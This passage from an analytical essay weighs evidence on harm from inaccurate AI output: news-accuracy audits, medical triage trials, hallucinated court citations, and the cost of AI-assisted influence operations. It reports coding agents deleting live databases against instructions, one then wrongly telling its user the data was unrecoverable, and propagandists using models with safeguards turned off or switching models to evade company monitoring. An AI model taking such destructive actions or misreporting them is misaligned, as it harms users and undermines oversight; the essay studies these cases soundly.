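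When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact and attributed them to the broadcaster. It also altered a quotation. Its supposed link to the programme led to a video from a British newspaper, which contained none of the information.

The error rate varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly, on details such as tariffs, and when they had to separate opinion from fact. They may be much more reliable on settled knowledge. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references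 on topics with broad scientific consensus.

The EBU figures warrant some caution. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their reporting, so they are not neutral judges. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do and which probably made sourcing errors more common. Still, the faults appeared in every language and at every broadcaster. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier round by the BBC alone. A low refusal rate is what one would expect if developers reward guessing.

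In that first round, 51% of the answers to the BBC's questions had a significant issue. The share fell to 37% in the second study. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

For its 2026 audit *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions covered simple facts and contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims around the more sensitive topics. But some answers gave outdated figures as current or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such answers look reasonable, but they can do as much harm as invented ones to someone trying to find out what help they are entitled to.

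Many people now read AI answers without opening a chatbot, because Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. Oumi, a company whose software detects errors in AI text, tested these summaries for the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the test, which used SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions with known answers. Of the 1,609 summaries from early 2026 that Oumi could assess, 91% contained the right answer. The Decoder reports 85% for the previous model, tested in October 2025.

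The test also checked whether the cited pages supported every claim in a summary, and 39% of the summaries were both correct and fully supported. Oumi calls the unsupported claims hallucinations, but some of them may well be true. A summary could also have used text elsewhere on the cited page that Oumi didn't check, or a source that Google didn't show. AI models did most of the checking, and people reviewed a small sample. The remaining 61% is therefore not the share of summaries that were false, although readers could not have verified those summaries from the cited passages.

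Google objected that people don't usually search for questions like those in SimpleQA and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores change by no more than about three percentage points on a version that Google has corrected. This answers the second objection but not the first. Estimates that Google gives millions of wrong answers an hour depend on ordinary searches being as hard as the test questions, and many surely aren't. The Decoder notes that the study did not examine whether people would have found better answers in the normal search results. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 9% error rate how much of the possible harm AI adds.

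### Whether people notice

In a nine-country Reuters Institute survey, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. People may be using these tools despite their doubts, or they may not think of a chatbot's answer as AI-made news.

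In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. The broadcasters considered this confidence misplaced, given the error rates they had found. But stated trust doesn't show how someone will treat a particular answer, because a trusting user may still question an odd claim and a sceptical one may accept it to save the time of checking.

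Source links are meant to make checking easier, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). This isn't always over-reliance, since a person could sensibly skip verifying every answer about the World Cup and save the effort for questions where a mistake would do more harm. But people who do click won't always find support for what they read. Oumi found that the cited pages supported only 67% of the individual claims in AI Overviews. Links could even make matters worse if readers take their mere presence as a sign of accuracy.

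Uncertain wording could be another warning sign. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to check the wrong answers in their test for expressions of doubt or alternative answers. It found them for 39% of the questions that Anthropic's models got wrong, but only 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Most errors therefore came without any sign of doubt. The researchers did not check the right answers, so even the Anthropic models may have hedged just as often when they were right, and it is unclear whether their doubts would help a reader spot errors.

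The evidence that fluent, confident answers fool people was still incomplete when Shao reviewed it in 2025. Shao cites Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that a conversational style made information from ChatGPT seem more credible. For hallucinations in particular, *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes the persuasive effect of fluency as speculative and in need of testing. Shao also considered it unknown how small disclaimers such as "AI may make mistakes" affect public trust, and reported that studies of labels on AI content had found mixed effects on how accurate people thought the content was. In one survey Shao cites, 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it.

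To measure how many errors people miss, researchers have to plant known errors and count how many of them people catch, which surveys of trust and clicks cannot show. Giving one group confident answers and other groups the same answers with doubts, links or warnings would show which of these help. The comparison would also have to include correct answers, because a warning that makes people reject everything is of little use.

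Some errors are probably hard to notice whatever the design, because a person who asks a question based on a mistaken assumption is unlikely to object when the model accepts it. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time. People also accept false premises. When Kelly and colleagues asked four human participants about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

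Their results also suggest that people's sense of what is hard is a poor guide to where a model will fail. The participants did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. Someone who checks only the answers that seem difficult would often check the wrong ones. However, anyone who looks at the image can catch a counting error, whereas readers usually have nothing to compare a wrong date or an outdated rule with.

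### Whether better models solve the problem

Even if all these figures are accurate, the problem could fade because models are improving fast. GPT-4o made a major error in 20.6% of the ChatGPT responses that OpenAI checked, more than four times the rate for gpt-5-thinking. On Kelly and colleagues' consistency measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. The Mythos 5.1 results show that a newer model can give more wrong answers than the one before it, but models are clearly improving overall. It was fair to call chatbots "often wrong" in 2023. That is too strong for the best models of late 2026 on simple factual questions, though it still fits cheaper models and may fit questions where the facts change from week to week.

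The usual reply is that people become less vigilant as errors get rarer, a concern raised in the 2021 DeepMind taxonomy, and that they give better models more important work. If errors fall from 20.6% to 4.8% of responses, people would have to act on more than four times as large a share of them to keep the harm the same through lower vigilance alone. That is possible only if they acted on less than about 23% of errors before, since the share cannot exceed 100%. If users already believed most of what they read, lower vigilance could offset only a small part of the improvement.

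Growth in use and in stakes has no such limit. The Reuters Institute figures imply that the share of people using AI for information each week rose by 58% in a year. If the number of questions grew at the same rate, a fall in the error rate from 15% to 9%, as in AI Overviews, would leave the number of wrong answers almost unchanged. If the error rate instead fell as steeply as it did from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking, the number of wrong answers would still drop by more than 60%. In either case, total harm could rise if people moved from asking about football to asking about their medication.

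None of the tests, audits and surveys described here measures whether people become less vigilant as models improve. An experiment could give each group of people an assistant that errs on 20%, 5% or 1% of questions, plant the same mistakes in all three, and compare how many each group catches. Kelly and colleagues do show that a run of good answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. When one of the 12 best models failed on any question in a family of four similar ones, it answered the other three correctly on all six tries in 61% to 85% of cases. A user who had tried those three first would have had good reason to trust the fourth answer.

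## Harm documented from relying on wrong answers

Premise 2 is that reliance on wrong answers already does substantial harm. Showing that a false answer caused added harm in a particular case requires tracing an injury or loss back to it and considering what would have happened without the AI system. Such evidence is far better in law than in health, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases a lawyer cites, while hardly anyone checks what a patient has read at home.

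### Medical decisions by the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, were each given up to two of ten written scenarios. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions without knowing what the first three had decided.

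Three groups each used a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the scenario |
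|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. If people using the models succeeded a third of the time, the control group's rate would be about 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and all groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

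One reason is that people left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

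The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly told one of them to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

This trial is weaker evidence for premise 2 than the gap between 95% and 34% suggests. The participants were not ill, and nobody was hurt. They chose the right action about as often with a model as without one, so the models added no measurable harm to the decision that matters most for safety. The trial also showed little over-reliance, since participants often failed to use a correct suggestion. More worryingly, the control group was 1.57 times more likely to identify "red flag" conditions, the most serious ones. A patient who never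 considers the dangerous explanation may wait too long to seek care. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit.

Tests of newer products have found errors that could be dangerous. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions. In 52% of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice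 would change were almost 12 times as high when friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

ChatGPT Health also erred in the other direction, recommending overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency. All 960 responses came from the same 60 cases, so the 52% figure depends on a fairly small number of different emergencies.

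The error rate also varies between chatbots. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared answers about depression in older people and found that ChatGPT recommended too little urgency in 10% of responses, Gemini in 15.6% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 22.2%. A Japanese test, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action when the symptoms called for it. The researchers warned that people could easily miss these failures if they judged the answers only by how plausible and fluent they sounded.

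None of these three tests followed a patient who took the advice. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that the tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments, but that no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to them. This is somewhat reassuring, but small studies can easily miss rare injuries. If a study follows 600 patients and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 200. Even a much lower rate would mean many injuries if millions of people used the tool.

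Evidence of actual injuries consists mainly of individual case reports. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the doctors Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks while doctors treated him for bromide poisoning.

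The injury is certain, but ChatGPT's part in it is less clear because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. The man may have read an answer that was true of cleaning products and applied it to food. If so, the answer was at fault for leaving out context, which Wachter and colleagues count as careless speech, but the man also misunderstood it.

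An earlier report, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024), describes a man who saw double after a heart procedure. The blood supply to part of his brain had been briefly interrupted, but ChatGPT offered a less worrying explanation, and he put off going to hospital for about a day. These reports show that wrong or incomplete answers can harm patients, but not how often this happens.

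### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It does not cover invented material that no court has noticed.

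Charlotin's count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings had reached 2,334 when Robert (2026) interviewed Charlotin in November for the ABA Journal article *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of the interview. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

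The decline may turn out to be smaller than it looks, because many decisions enter the database late. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave an estimated total of 712 cases. Excluding the 1,390 cases from 2026, the latest count is 944, about a third higher than that estimate. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow as well. Fewer invented citations would also not necessarily mean fewer errors, since Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client.

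Most of the people who relied on the false citations had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database as of 12 October. It counted 885 in which people represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

Hicks explains that people without lawyers often turn to AI because they cannot get one. They can lose a lot. In a 2023 case in Maine, the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's costs. But it is often hard to tell whether invented citations changed the result. An Australian appeal court found that the authorities a self-represented man had cited did not exist, but it also found no merit in his grounds of appeal, so he would presumably have lost anyway.

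The penalties for lawyers are mostly modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000. These figures include fines and some awards of legal fees. The largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Given that maximum and the 69 figures of $5,000 or more, the total must be between $345,000 and about $8 million. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases.

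These amounts do not measure the harm done by the errors, because courts also punish lawyers for how they behave afterwards. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first case to attract wide attention, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and supplied supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty largely because they had avoided finding out the truth and misled the court. Vaquill describes two 2026 cases in which one appeal court indicated that more candid lawyers would probably have received lighter penalties, and another that they might have.

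AI errors in legal filings also harm people other than the lawyers who submit them. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, warned in a January 2026 ruling that these mistakes waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, according to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. Courts can make the responsible lawyer repay some of the money. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer had to pay the provincial law society $31,150, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert. Clients may suffer too. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute, so they lost their lawyer and any time spent on the faulty filings. Citizen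 Digital notes that some lawyers still win despite their hallucinated citations because they are right on the merits.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". The known penalties in the database are small and courts caught the errors, which supports his view. An invented case that helped decide a lawsuit without anyone noticing would be much worse, but it would not be in the database.

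### Businesses, governments and software agents

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

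The Moffatt case is unusually clear evidence of harm, because the false answer, the purchase and the loss are all on record. But the chatbot may not have been a language model of the kind discussed here, since Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the airline did not tell the tribunal what sort of software it was. The case is therefore better evidence of who should pay for false answers than of how much harm language models do.

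The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a language model, and the firm agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

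The government said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. If so, the main harm was that taxpayers paid for careless work and officials had reason to doubt the rest of it. An invented source could do more damage if it supported a decision to cut someone's benefits, but nobody showed that this happened.

Software agents, which carry out tasks themselves, have also destroyed data by mistake. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database despite his instructions not to change anything. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

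Two accounts from 2026 describe AI agents deleting live databases. Alexey Grigorev, who runs a website for online courses, wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that he had let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, manage his servers. It ran a command that deleted the site's database, which held about two and a half years of students' work. He blamed himself for relying on the agent too much. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that an agent using another Anthropic model had deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test system.

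In all three cases the owners got their data back, so the lasting harm was mostly lost time and disruption for customers. The accidents also depended on what people had allowed the agents to do. A false answer about a database does no damage if someone who understands the request has to approve the deletion. But companies use agents to avoid having someone check every step, and the next company to lose its data may not have a copy that the agent can't reach.

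### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. Nobody has shown publicly that the strike resulted from over-reliance on a language model. If it did, it killed more people than all the other incidents described here.

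Erfan's newsletter relies on a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* identifies the AI system as Maven, made by Palantir. The newsletter's and the article's headlines both go further than the findings, in which AI was only one of several contributing causes.

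Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the US military had tightened its targeting procedures, but the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility at that time.

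Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's head, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision, but that person could still rely too heavily on the AI by approving a recommendation without checking it properly.

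Investigators would have to establish what the software showed its users about the building before counting the strike as harm from an inaccurate output. If Maven displayed an old military record that listed the building as a legitimate target, the error was in the intelligence. The case would support a claim about language models only if one of them produced the false statement, and Maven includes other kinds of software.

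They would also need to establish what people would have done without the system. Analysts working from the same outdated images might have chosen the same building. But Maven may have led them to approve targets faster than they could check them. Newsweek reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Several teams can work at once and may have prepared many of the targets earlier, so this figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The time they spent on it, and whether the software displayed a warning that its information was old, would be much better evidence of over-reliance.

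*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced civilian harm there. This gives some reason for concern about such systems in general, but it does not settle what happened in Minab. The US military responded partly by using more AI, this time to verify its intelligence, which makes sense only if it thinks the technology can also prevent such mistakes.

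### Errors compared with the alternative

All these cases leave out the people whom correct answers helped. The strongest reason to include them comes from a Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026, that tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of them. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and 22% without it. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

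Out of 100 of the hard cases, physicians would miss the diagnosis in 64 and the system in 17. A record of AI incidents might include a patient harmed by one of the system's 17 errors, but it would omit the 47 or more diagnoses that the system got right and physicians would have missed. A long list of AI errors is therefore compatible with a large reduction in harm.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a case in steps. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that it simulates a panel of medical experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and that it revises its theories as results come in. Ordinary models can also do well at this. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of cases without it, with tests and visits costing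 an estimated $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184.

That earlier version compared the system with 21 physicians, who averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that 21 physicians were too few for broad conclusions and that they were not allowed to use textbooks or consult colleagues. In Microsoft's new results, access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind the system, which partly answers the criticism. However, the study compared the system with individual generalists, whereas a patient with a very puzzling illness would often see a team of specialists.

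A more serious problem is that the cases were simulated, which can be misleading. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. The simulation also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult when naming conditions.

MAI-DxO may avoid some of the problems that Bean and colleagues found, because it chooses what to ask and patients don't need to know which symptoms matter. But a real patient may misunderstand a question, hide an embarrassing symptom, or ignore the diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. EconoTimes reports no start date. The study will not show whether patients end up healthier unless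 the researchers also follow what happens to them.

Giving the system to physicians instead of patients might not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians using a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. If people often reject correct answers, patients miss some of the benefit AI could provide.

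The right comparison also depends on who is asking. If someone consults a chatbot because their next appointment is three weeks away, the chatbot should not be compared with a doctor in the room. Bean and colleagues' trial is the closest comparison for people at home with a search engine, and it found no improvement in their decisions about what to do. The Microsoft results are good evidence that AI could prevent a great deal of harm, but they do not show that the chatbots people use today prevent more harm than they cause.

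### Why nobody has a total

Nobody has added up the harm from inaccurate outputs, and the available records are too incomplete to allow it. People who follow bad advice at home have no duty to report it and may never learn that it was wrong. Doctors may not ask whether a patient consulted a chatbot, and the conversation may no longer exist when someone looks for it. Charlotin's list is long partly because judges write their decisions down, so its length is weak evidence of whether AI does more harm in courts than at home.

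The records also measure different things. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted dangerous recommendations, Charlotin counts court decisions, and the companies whose databases disappeared counted lost data and working hours. Combining them would require deciding how many wasted court hearings are as bad as one poisoning. Even within a single field, the number of people who used AI without incident is usually unknown. Vaquill points out nobody knows how many court filings written with AI were never challenged, so Charlotin's database can't show an error rate.

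The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of premise 2. Relying on false answers has hurt some people and cost others money, but most of the well-documented losses are small, and the worst case, Minab, remains unresolved. The harm could still be substantial in medicine, where AI systems gave dangerous advice in tests and few people would notice or report the effects of following it.

Emergency departments could narrow this gap by asking every patient for a few months whether they had looked for advice before coming, where they had looked, and what the advice was. Researchers could then compare how long similar patients waited before coming after using a chatbot, a search engine or neither. The survey would miss people who died at home or never came, but it would include those who came because of correct chatbot advice, so it would begin to measure the benefits as well as the harm.

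## Whether language models make influence operations cheaper

Premise 3, that spreading false text was always harder than making it, is partly about cost. If writing is a small part of an operation's budget, making it almost free won't save much. But language models now do some of an operation's other work too.

### The work in an influence operation

To run an influence operation, someone has to plan it, write and translate the content, build the websites and fake personas that publish it, get real people to see it, and report to the client.

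Models reduce the labour of writing and translating. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state news outlet, had used its model Claude to turn Romanian news stories, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. According to Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026), Sputnik Moldova and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti published the articles. The operation also amplified invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary elections of September 2025. An editor who knows both languages could do this without a model, but more slowly.

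With machine translation, an operation also no longer needs fluent writers and can hire people for their loyalty instead. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) points out that language mistakes used to alert people to foreign schemes and that generative AI helps to avoid them.

Models probably save little on planning, because a few people can plan a campaign that takes hundreds to carry out. They may still improve the plans. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that American adversaries have used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told her that such tools can help them choose audiences. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns.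 None of this shows that the plans were better than the ones the planners would have made without AI.

A model can also save labour on personas and websites, which need a lot of text, such as biographies and articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used invented journalists and a fake think tank as cover.

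The evidence for more elaborate personas is weaker. According to researchers on a Lawfare podcast, documents attributed to the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Axios, which could not verify the documents, reported that the company had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the claims.

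Language models are good at office work such as writing reports for clients. The people behind the Russian operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT to prepare reports for their superiors, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). This saves the operators time but doesn't bring them more readers. It might even waste the client's money if a well-written report makes a failing campaign look successful.

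That leaves getting the content seen, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered the hard part. A model cannot do this simply by writing more.

### Musser's cost model

In 2023 few people had tried to calculate what a model would save a propagandist. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, did so for short social media posts. He assumed that a person would read the model's drafts and approve the good ones, perhaps after light editing. His calculation has five variables:

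- *w* is the writer's hourly wage.
- *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour.
- *α* is how many times faster a person can generate and review a draft than write a post.
- *p* is the share of drafts that are usable.
- *IC* is the cost of running the model to produce one draft.

A post written by hand costs *w*/*L*, and a usable post from the model costs (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)/*p*. Dividing by *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, accounts for the drafts the operator pays for but discards. If one draft in four is usable, each usable post costs as much as four drafts.

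Running the model costs very little compared with wages, so using it saves money if *α*, the speed of reviewing drafts relative to writing posts, is greater than 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. If one draft in four is usable, a person has to review drafts more than four times as fast as they could write posts.

Musser estimated wages and output from press reports about Russian operations, especially the Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts. The reports suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of $0.44 a post. His only evidence on reviewing speed came from studies of programmers using AI coding tools, so he let *α* range from 2 to 10.

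He then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. On average, AI became cheaper than writing by hand once about 25% of drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Almost all of that uncertainty came from *α*. If 75% of drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two thirds of its writing costs, though the interval is very wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

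A threshold of 25% is low. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles and only two strayed from the intended point. Staying on point is a lenient test of usefulness, but current models are far better writers. OpenAI's researchers had expected the need to read the outputs to hold propagandists back. In Musser's cost model, this reading accounts for most of the remaining cost, but using AI is still much cheaper. An operator who only wants to distract people and doesn't care about the quality of each post can skip the reading.

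Musser also calculated whether AI companies could cancel the savings by catching propagandists and closing their accounts. If a closed model produced 75% usable drafts and the only alternative was writing by hand, the company would need at least a 4% chance of detecting misuse in each output to deter propagandists completely. But if propagandists could download a model that produced 70% usable drafts, they would switch to it when monitoring made the closed model more expensive to use. Monitoring could then add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, a quarter of the $3 million saving.

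Some operators have since switched to freely downloadable models. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used Chinese ones, in most cases with the safeguards turned off. Others kept using ChatGPT and Claude even though the companies were watching. Musser had also expected something like this, because propagandists may prefer the easiest model to use over the cheapest.

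### From cheaper posts to cheaper campaigns

In a hypothetical example, a writer who earns $10 an hour and writes 5 posts in that time costs $2.00 a post. The same person can review 50 AI drafts an hour, which costs $0.20 a draft. Generating each draft costs another $0.01, and half of the drafts are usable, so each usable post costs $0.21 ÷ 0.5 = $0.42. This cuts the cost of writing by 79%, but the cost of the whole campaign falls only slightly if writing is a small part of it.

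If writing makes up 20% of the campaign's budget, cutting the cost of writing by 79% makes the whole campaign only about 16% cheaper (79% of 20%). Even if the writing were free, the campaign would be only 20% cheaper.

Musser stated that he had calculated only the cost of writing. He assumed that the propagandist already had a large network of accounts, and he noted that maintaining one often costs more than the content. Nobody has published reliable figures on how operations divide their budgets, and the 20% here is a guess. If writing were 80% of the budget, as it might be for a site that publishes long articles, the same AI tool would make the campaign 63% cheaper.

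The effect also depends on whether costs other than writing rise with each post. The table shows what a campaign could buy for $100,000 if, before adopting AI, it spent $2 per post on writing and $8 per post on everything else.

| How the campaign works | Average cost of a post | Posts for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People write the posts | $10.00 | 10,000 |
| AI drafts, other costs still $8 a post | $8.42 | 11,876 |
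| AI drafts, other costs halved to $4 a post | $4.42 | 22,624 |
| AI drafts, other costs fixed at $80,000 | $2.10 | 47,619 |

The second row fits an operation whose accounts keep getting banned, because extra posts require extra accounts. The last row fits one whose accounts can each publish any number of posts. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise describes the first operation well, but not the second, which publishes almost five times as much for the same money, though people may not read the additional 37,619 posts.

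Language models save a government little money. At Musser's average of $0.44 per post, writing 10 million posts by hand costs $4.4 million. He cites public contracts suggesting that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020, so the cost of writing posts was hardly an obstacle. A department whose budget depends on how many people it employs might not want to save labour.

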